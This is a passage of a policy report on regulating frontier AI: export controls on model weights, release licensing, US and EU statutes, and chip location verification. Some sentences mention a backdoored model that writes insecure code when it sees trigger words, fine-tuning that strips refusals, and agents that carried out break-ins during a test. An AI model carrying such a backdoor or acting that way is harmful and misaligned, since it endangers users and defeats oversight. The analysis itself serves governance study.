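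| China's Announcement No. 48, October 2026 | Transfer of the technology, but not use through an API | In the draft, models that meet any of several conditions | Excluded | Registration is in force; the list was a draft when issued |

### What the Chinese rules mean for open releases

The rules exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. According to 荣, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would be covered because of its ranking, but it is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit, and the rules cover it because its weights are private.

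New releases are less certain. The spokesperson promised that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they apply. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the registration duty began. So far, the new system hasn't prevented leading Chinese companies from releasing models openly.

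An automatic licence gives the government advance notice of each release by a company that complies. It would also be easier for officials to start refusing licences than to create a new licence requirement, because they would only have to change how they treat applications. Whether they intend to do so is unknown. The current policy clearly favours open release.

The registration form has fields for a recipient and a destination, but a public download has neither. The promised automatic licences may not help a model trained on core data, which the draft would prohibit exporting, and a developer may struggle to show that trillions of training tokens contain none. The draft also prohibits exporting technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Many general-purpose models can do both, so these entries could cover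 most frontier models, whatever their size, if officials read them broadly.

Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mainly want clearer operating instructions. The commentary also argues that China regulates the act of exporting, while the United States discriminates between countries. The text of the announcement applies to every destination, but the promise of easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, also reported by Xinhua, means destinations will matter in practice.

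### Proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models

American politicians have proposed restricting Chinese models in the United States as well as exports of American ones. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular worldwide, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics thought the bill was so broad that downloading DeepSeek's weights could become a crime. A narrower bill from June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies.

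Security is a reasonable argument for the narrower kind of ban. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code when certain words appear in a request, and testers may not know which words to try. Agencies that handle secrets can sensibly refuse that risk. The more common fear, that a model will send users' data to China, applies to DeepSeek's own app but not to a copy of its weights running on an American server.

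A general ban on Chinese open models would be expensive because many Americans use them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, reports that these models have steadily gained popularity in the United States because they cost less, and that Microsoft was reportedly considering offering a US-hosted version of DeepSeek.

Those users would have to switch to a hosted American model, which may cost more, or to an American open-weight one. A company that needs to keep its data on its own machines would lose about three months of progress, the gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models on Raschka's measure in early December. University researchers would lose models they can inspect, and security researchers would need an exemption to study the models attackers use.

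American companies that sell hosted models would gain customers from such a ban, although Amodei, who runs one of them, opposes it. The technology companies that signed the July 2026 letter for an open AI ecosystem also opposed restrictions, but many of them benefit from cheap models that they can build on or host.

Criminals would lose the least, since they could ignore the ban or run the models abroad.

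The US government could also forbid Americans from publishing weights. A writer in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who each user is, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The writer recommends judging each model separately. That would restrict American developers less, but under either approach a Chinese or French developer could publish an equivalent of any model the US government held back.

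### The encryption precedent

The closest precedent for controlling weights is the US attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed strong encryption as a weapon of war and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally sell products abroad if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

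A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley used a network of ordinary computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Netscape, then a leading browser maker, offered its software in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for foreigners.

Copying made US export controls on encryption software hard to enforce from the beginning. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

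Three lawsuits tested whether the government could treat code differently from a book. The government let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook on encryption, but not a disk containing the same code. In 1996 a federal court in Washington ruled for the government, reasoning that the rule targeted what the disk could do and not any ideas it expressed.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, was more successful in challenging the licence requirement, which applied to an encryption program he had written as a student at Berkeley and wanted to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain their ideas to each other. It found that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. But the court withdrew this ruling so that a larger panel could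 rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

In April 2000 another appeals court agreed, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. No final appeals ruling struck down the encryption controls, though people often say that the courts did. The lawsuits, the easy availability of foreign encryption, and software companies that were losing sales all put pressure on the government.

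The case for control is in some ways stronger for model weights than for encryption. By the 1990s mathematicians around the world could write a strong encryption program, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model. A government can therefore delay the spread of weights by persuading those companies not to publish them. Encryption also mainly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

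The two cases look much alike after publication. Prosecuting Zimmermann could not have removed PGP from foreign computers. The export controls also did lasting damage to the people they were meant to protect. Websites kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use them to break into supposedly secure connections, including those of American users.

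### Constitutional and statutory limits

Developers can cite the encryption cases to argue that publishing weights is also speech, but the argument is harder to make for weights than for source code. Bernstein won because people read source code to learn what other researchers think, and nobody reads weights that way. A court could decide that weights are more like a machine than an essay. In the developers' favor, releasing weights is a way of sharing scientific results, researchers study them to learn how models work, and a language model's output is mostly text.

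Courts may settle on a middle position, as a federal appeals court did in 2001 when it considered a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but allowed Congress to restrict the program because of what it did when run. To justify this kind of restriction, the government must show that it has an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and isn't restricting much more speech than necessary.

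A ban on publishing models that could help someone build a pandemic virus might pass this test, because the aim is serious and most models could still be published. A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would be harder to defend, since it would block harmless models because of where they come from. Americans also have a right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist material from abroad.

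If publishing model weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts regard with particular suspicion. The Supreme Court has required film licensing to have short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and a confidential letter that applies "until further notice" has neither.

The government has a better chance in court when Congress acts and national security is at stake. In January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States. The justices accepted the government's concern about the data TikTok collected from 170 million Americans. The precedent applies more readily to a hosted Chinese AI service than to a downloaded model, which needn't send any data to its developer.

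Statutory limits on the government's powers may matter sooner than the First Amendment. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. This seems to make it harder for BIS to interpret the word "release" broadly, but the decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act's provisions on judicial review. A company challenging an export order therefore has to argue that the order violates the Constitution or goes clearly beyond what the statute allows. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Court said that the second argument rarely succeeds.

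The government could instead try sanctions law, which the president can use in a declared emergency. Harvard Law Review notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", an exception Congress wrote to protect the exchange of books, films and news. Legion Legaltech argued in its complaint that Fable 5's answers belong in that category. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read new powers into this law, and ruled in February 2026 that the president could not use it to impose tariffs.

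Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by specifying in a new statute whether access to a hosted model is an export, which models the rule covers and how quickly a company can appeal. The statute could not remove the constitutional problem of licensing publication, but a narrow law supported by clear evidence would be more likely than the June letter to survive a court challenge.

### What export controls can still reach after publication

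In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Existing US law offers a few such chokepoints.

Chips remain the most important, although controlling them mainly affects people who want to run many copies of a model.

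Legal controls can also cover skilled help. US rules restrict what Americans may do for foreign military-intelligence agencies, even when no controlled item changes hands. An American engineer who adapts a published model for such an agency could therefore break the law, although anyone may download the model itself. This could slow an agency that lacks its own experts, but China's agencies have plenty of them.

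The exclusion for published material covers only what the developer has published. If a company further trains an open-weight model on secret data about aircraft engines, the new weights are private, and export law can apply to them as it does to other technical information. The same is true of unreleased training code.

Another essay in Just Security argues that controls can delay rivals and make it harder for them to reach the frontier, but can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere share and adapt open models. For weights, the best opportunity to cause that delay is before the first release, while the developer still holds the only copies. But an export rule alone can't stop the developer from publishing the weights as long as the law exempts whatever is published.

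## Licensing and review before release

A release licence, unlike an export rule, can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. China has a similar system for online services. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which pays most attention to political content. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 its officials began to influence when frontier models are released and who gets them first.

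### What a release licence has to settle

A licensing law has to specify who must apply. Usually this is the company that trained the model, but other companies fine-tune models and sell the result. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold would miss some of the most dangerous changes, such as removing a model's trained refusals of harmful requests, which takes far less computing power.

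The law must also define which models it covers. A developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use for training, but that is only a rough guide to danger. Tests of what a model can do, such as breaking into a network, are a better guide, but the results come after the developer has spent most of the money. Some laws also consider the developer's revenue, which spares small companies the paperwork even if their models are dangerous.

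The applicant then submits evidence, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the results of outside testers' attempts to get past the safeguards, and a plan for securing the weights. Officials may repeat some of the tests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testing should include a copy of the model without its trained refusals, because users will be able to remove them.

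Officials need a standard for judging the evidence. Under an absolute standard, they refuse a model that could do too much harm, whatever else is on the market. Under a marginal standard, they consider only what the model adds to the harm that existing models make possible. Anthropic was in effect arguing for a marginal standard in June when it said that other public models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could. A marginal standard avoids pointless refusals, but officials could approve a series of models that each add a little danger and together add a lot. It also makes officials' decisions depend on the least cautious developer, since one dangerous open release makes every equivalent model easier to approve.

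Deadlines matter too, because an open-weight equivalent of the model under review may appear within months. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a maximum length for the review and five possible outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

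Drug regulation has the opposite default, since a new drug stays off the market until the regulator approves it. De Mooy's default works fairly well for hosted models, because a provider can withdraw one the next day if officials find a problem, but it works badly for open-weight models, because revoking a licence doesn't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing became a mainstream proposal in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft published a plan the same month that would also have licensed the data centres where companies train and run highly capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose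 models. Critics replied that the companies calling for licensing could most easily afford it.

Congress passed none of this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results, but it didn't require them to get permission to continue. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

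California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

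### From the Mythos alarm to Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration took office opposed to such rules. It changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws with little human help. A legal summary on Mondaq names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the models that changed officials' minds.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before, when some of them were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Even at that point, the order would have given the government no mandatory powers. A leaked draft had given the government 90 days to examine a model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June, without a ceremony, gave it 30.

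The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed as Executive Order 14409, told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The definition does not consider biological weapons, which worry many supporters of licensing more than hacking does.

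The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days come before the partners get access, so the public may wait longer, although news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release.

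Under the order's final clause, none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can decline to hand over its model, but it can't refuse the label or see or contest the benchmark behind it. The label has no legal consequences under the order, but it could still matter to a company that sells to the government or fears the government's other powers.

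The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies more ordinary weaknesses. A major developer may not take part, the definition may leave out important models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Government systems that hold sensitive details of unreleased models would also be attractive to hackers.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

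OpenAI was the first company to go through something like this review, before the framework existed. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

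Officials finished the framework at the end of July but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework.

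The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. That month the government agreed to produce key documents, but it later declined to, according to The Information. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government listed 30 records and withheld all of them.

The list shows that the framework is seven pages long and that the government cites a draft executive order from May for its legal authority. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the last from 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they had a framework, and they continued for at least six weeks afterwards.

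### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. It says no single step created a licensing system, but a company can't freely refuse a request from a government that has just forced a competitor's best model off the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the programme involuntary licensing. Published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, it adds that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

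The White House denied in June that it was overseeing all new models and said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation, PBS reported. An article in Just Security gives a legal reason to doubt that the order created a licence. A compulsory permit needs a statute, the order doesn't cite one, and courts would quickly block a permit requirement that lacked one. This legal limit protects only a company willing to sue, and OpenAI did what officials asked.

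The claim is mostly right for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted an open launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched broadly only after they agreed. But OpenAI got few of the protections that a licence normally gives an applicant. It had no published standard to meet, no firm deadline and no right of appeal, and officials could still change their minds after approving the launch. The evidence comes mainly from two companies in the summer of 2026, and doesn't show whether other developers have since refused to take part or what happened to any that did.

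Some people who call the system licensing still accept government review. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and judicial review. De Mooy also considers a security review before release reasonable. OpenAI went further in a strategy paper published alongside the order, calling for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (summarised in The Decoder). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block a release that threatens national security.

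The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thinks voluntary testing is enough. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before launch, and companies could share any model with new abilities a few weeks early without a new law. The institute expects that whichever administration inherits a power to block releases will use it as a political weapon. Voluntary testing can find a danger in time, but it gives the government no way to stop a company that sees the results and launches anyway.

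Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the economic objection that holding back American models helps Chinese competitors. How much it helps depends on how those competitors make progress. A Chinese developer that trains its models independently gains a month on an American company that waits a month. One that relies on distilling the American model has to wait too, because it can't collect answers from a model that hasn't been released.

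### Duties set by statute

The European Union and some US states have imposed legal duties on developers without requiring them to ask permission. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can also designate dangerous models below the threshold.

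Under the EU's AI Act, officials don't approve models in advance, but they can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks of using its models internally. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill that would have forbidden the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer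 to California's law.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark | None by law; up to 30 days' government access for developers that take part | Framework finished in July 2026 and unpublished |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
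| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, adjustable; duties rise with the developer's size | Published safety framework, incident reports, outside audits for the largest developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

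A developer can tell in advance whether these state laws apply to it, which it can't do with the NSA's threshold. But the laws leave the release decision with the developer. A company that publishes a frank report saying its model is dangerous and then releases the model may have complied with SB 53.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July, would create a national version of these duties. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would write the detailed rules and license private auditors. The very largest developers would have to hire one of these auditors to assess their safety work continuously. The bill would not license the models themselves.

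The sponsors of a bipartisan federal bill on advanced AI want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier draft from two of the sponsors would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal law that replaces SB 53 and the RAISE Act would improve safety only if its requirements were at least as strong as theirs.

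In September, senators were considering a stronger power, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under a "duty of care", the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Under such a law, a developer could release a model without a licence, but officials could step in if the developer's proof was poor. This would cost less than licensing every model, but it would work only if officials stepped in before the weights were public.

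The talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). The Center for American Progress mentions an AI Kill Switch Act, which it groups with the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt to deal with the problem.

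### How computing thresholds go out of date

Most of these measures apply only above a threshold of training computation, which becomes less effective as capable models need less computation to train. GPT-5 is above the EU's threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, while Kimi K2.5, a roughly equal model trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations, is below it. The EU's strictest duties therefore don't apply to Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission designates it individually. Neither model reaches the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations.

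The earlier formula for falling costs also gives the useful life of a threshold, if the threshold replaces the smaller developer's budget. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26. The computation needed for that ability must fall tenfold, or halve about 3.3 times, before a developer can train an equivalent model below the threshold. At the nine-month rate from image recognition, that takes 30 months. At the rate implied by GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, which is probably too fast to be typical, it takes about 5 months.

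The threshold of 10^26 operations also becomes too strict as computing gets cheaper. If hardware keeps improving at its past rate, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $25 million in four years. More companies will be able to afford runs that large, and they will have to comply even if their models are unremarkable by then.

Developers can also improve a model without much more training. De Mooy points out that fine-tuning and other late steps can change what a model can do without taking it over the computing-power threshold, and that a company can structure its training to stay below it. She would therefore use computing power only as a first screen, to decide which models officials test. Officials would reassess a model after any important change, consider whether the developer planned to publish the weights, and update the criteria as methods improve.

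This is probably the best use for a threshold. As with the limit on rented chips, a regulator would have to raise the threshold over time if it wanted to cover only frontier models, and lower it if it wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of capability. The NSA's benchmark avoids this particular problem because it measures hacking ability directly.

### Models and uses that a release licence misses

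A US release licence wouldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in China. The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed foreign models, but this would have the same weakness as the proposed bans on Chinese models. EU law applies to foreign developers that put their models on the European market, but it is hard to enforce against a developer with no office or assets there. Supporters of licensing can reply that a licence would still be useful. If foreign open-weight models are three months behind, a review of the leading American models can give defenders up to three months.

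Open-weight models from American developers may also escape review. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the August framework covers models whose developers don't release their code to the public. If so, a developer could avoid review by publishing its model, even though publishing it is riskier.

The case for reviewing open-weight models before release is strong because the review is the last chance to prevent a mistake. With a hosted model, officials who discover a danger after launch can ask the provider for a new filter, as happened with Fable 5. The main argument against reviewing open-weight models is that American developers would publish less while Chinese ones carried on, so users would switch to Chinese models without becoming any safer. That argument is convincing for a model no more capable than those people can already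 download, but much weaker for the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability. A review could therefore be quick for most open releases and thorough for the few models more capable than existing ones.

A release licence also doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. OpenAI's agents carried out their July break-ins during a test, so no rule about selling or publishing a model would have applied. A thief could also steal the weights while the developer was waiting for permission. Requiring a licence earlier, for training or internal use, would cover more of the danger, but officials would have to follow a company's daily research, and a refusal would stop the company from finding out what its model could do. California's lighter approach gives the state summaries of internal risks but no power to refuse permission.

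De Mooy adds that many risks come from systems of several AI agents that share tools and data. Each model could pass its own test while the combination did something no one had tested for. She would hold whoever assembles the system responsible for it, as well as the company that trained the models.

### Favouritism, secrecy and small developers

Officials who can hold back a product can also help its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had. The narrower suspicion that officials were only punishing Anthropic is somewhat less likely because they also held up GPT-5.6, its main rival's model, two weeks later.

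The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the delay. By August about 100 organisations had early access, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank that gets a model a month early can use it to find and fix flaws, while a smaller bank without early access stays exposed until the public launch or later. The government says it is withholding the names partly because they come from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish the criteria.

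Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about which models qualify. De Mooy notes that, in its export controls, the US government has for decades published its limits on chips and encryption while keeping its methods of assessment secret. It could do the same for AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review and publishing yearly figures on how many models it examined, for how long and with what result. But in June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, although the results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July.

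In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If so, it could shut out the UK's AISI, which helped test Fable 5 before launch, and make the American review worse.

Small developers have reason to fear a licence even if officials are fair. A hypothetical application cost of $2 million would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 40% to that of a $5 million one. The biggest companies can also shape the rules. The White House reportedly sent an early draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which edited it together (Data Privacy + Security Insider). Smaller and open-source developers told Fortune they worried that the arrangement would entrench the leading companies.

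Exempting small companies spares them the cost of review but leaves a safety gap, because a company with modest revenue can distil a larger company's model or fine-tune an open one. A better rule would exempt a small company only if its model scored below a published level on a cheap standard test. If the model scored above that level, the government would pay for a full review. This would add a few reviews each year, which would cost little compared with what the largest developers spend on training one model.

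## Monitoring chips, data centres, models and incidents

A licence or an export ban has little force if officials can't tell when somebody breaks it. Monitoring can supply that information, but the word can refer to monitoring chips, data centres, models or incidents, and each kind depends on different observers and misses different things.

| Instrument | Who observes | What it reveals | What escapes it | Once weights are public |
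|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Chipmakers, BIS, private auditors | Whether a chip is in a permitted country | Chips in transit or offline, and how people use a chip | Still work |
| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies | Who rents computing power, and how much | People with their own hardware, front companies, small users | Work only for people who rent |
| Tracking of released models | Government testers, hosting sites, researchers | What a model can do, and which public models derive from it | Private copies and private changes | Begins at that point |
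| Incident reports | Developers, hosts, victims | Harm and near misses | Harm that nobody notices or connects with AI | Hosts' reports stop; victims' reports continue |

### Measuring how far away a chip is

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals may not get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, instead recommends timing how long a chip takes to respond.

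A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip has answered, and measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

If a signal takes t milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip must be within 150t kilometres of the sender, because light covers 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. In optical fibre light covers about 200, which lowers the limit to 100t. The true distance is usually shorter still, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

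In IAPS's example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and rules out China. If the company has secretly sold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometres. That range covers both Japan and China, so the result gives investigators a reason to look but doesn't prove the chip is in China.

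The example depends on the assumed signal speed. A determined smuggler could use a radio or laser link, which is faster than fibre, so the safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum. On that assumption, the measurement from Osaka would only place the chip that is really in Tokyo within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, which is just far enough to include Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would rule out Shanghai, because a round trip of 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 kilometres of that landmark.

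Slow networks cause false alarms. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. In that time a signal in fibre could reach a point 35,600 kilometres away and return. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the delay can't rule out any location. IAPS expected chips in permitted places to fail the strict test often, perhaps more than half the time. To avoid spending their time on bad connections, officials would need landmarks close to the data centres they care about.

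### How owners could cheat

Delaying the chip's replies doesn't help a smuggler much, because it only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away. Leasing a private fibre line can avoid the usual detours, but the signal still can't travel faster than light. An attacker who takes control of a landmark can report false times.

In another attack, somebody with the chip in a laboratory might extract its secret key, then leave a decoy in Malaysia that uses the key to respond to location checks while the chip is in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. A program makes parts of the chip race to update a counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. On 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it picked the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time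 from the better of two runs.

But the fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, which is a problem for a test that depends on milliseconds. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a round trip by fibre to a place 2,900 kilometres away. Tee and Happel list such speed-ups among their open questions, along with whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

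No version of the method can locate a chip that is switched off, so it can't track chips on their way from the factory to the data centre. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), US authorities have tracked some chips in transit by hiding trackers in the packaging of selected shipments, and sometimes inside the servers. A buyer could also keep a data centre off the internet. The chips would then fail to respond, which would be suspicious but wouldn't reveal where they are.

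Physical checks can fill some of these gaps. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers tried to deceive inspectors by filling a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one smuggler posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors can reduce costs by directing a live video tour instead of travelling, but the video could be AI-generated.

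A cheaper idea is to pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a US embassy or consulate. If a share f of the owner's chips is missing and officials ask for n chips, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Nvidia could not account for about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 37%. Five requests to produce randomly chosen chips would have had a 90% chance of including at least one of the 50,000. If those chips were in boxes in another Malaysian warehouse, Megaspeed could have cleared itself by producing them. Such checks need a register of serial numbers, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't have, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

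People inside a smuggling company know things that technical monitoring does not reveal. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who tell BIS about illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

### The Chip Security Act

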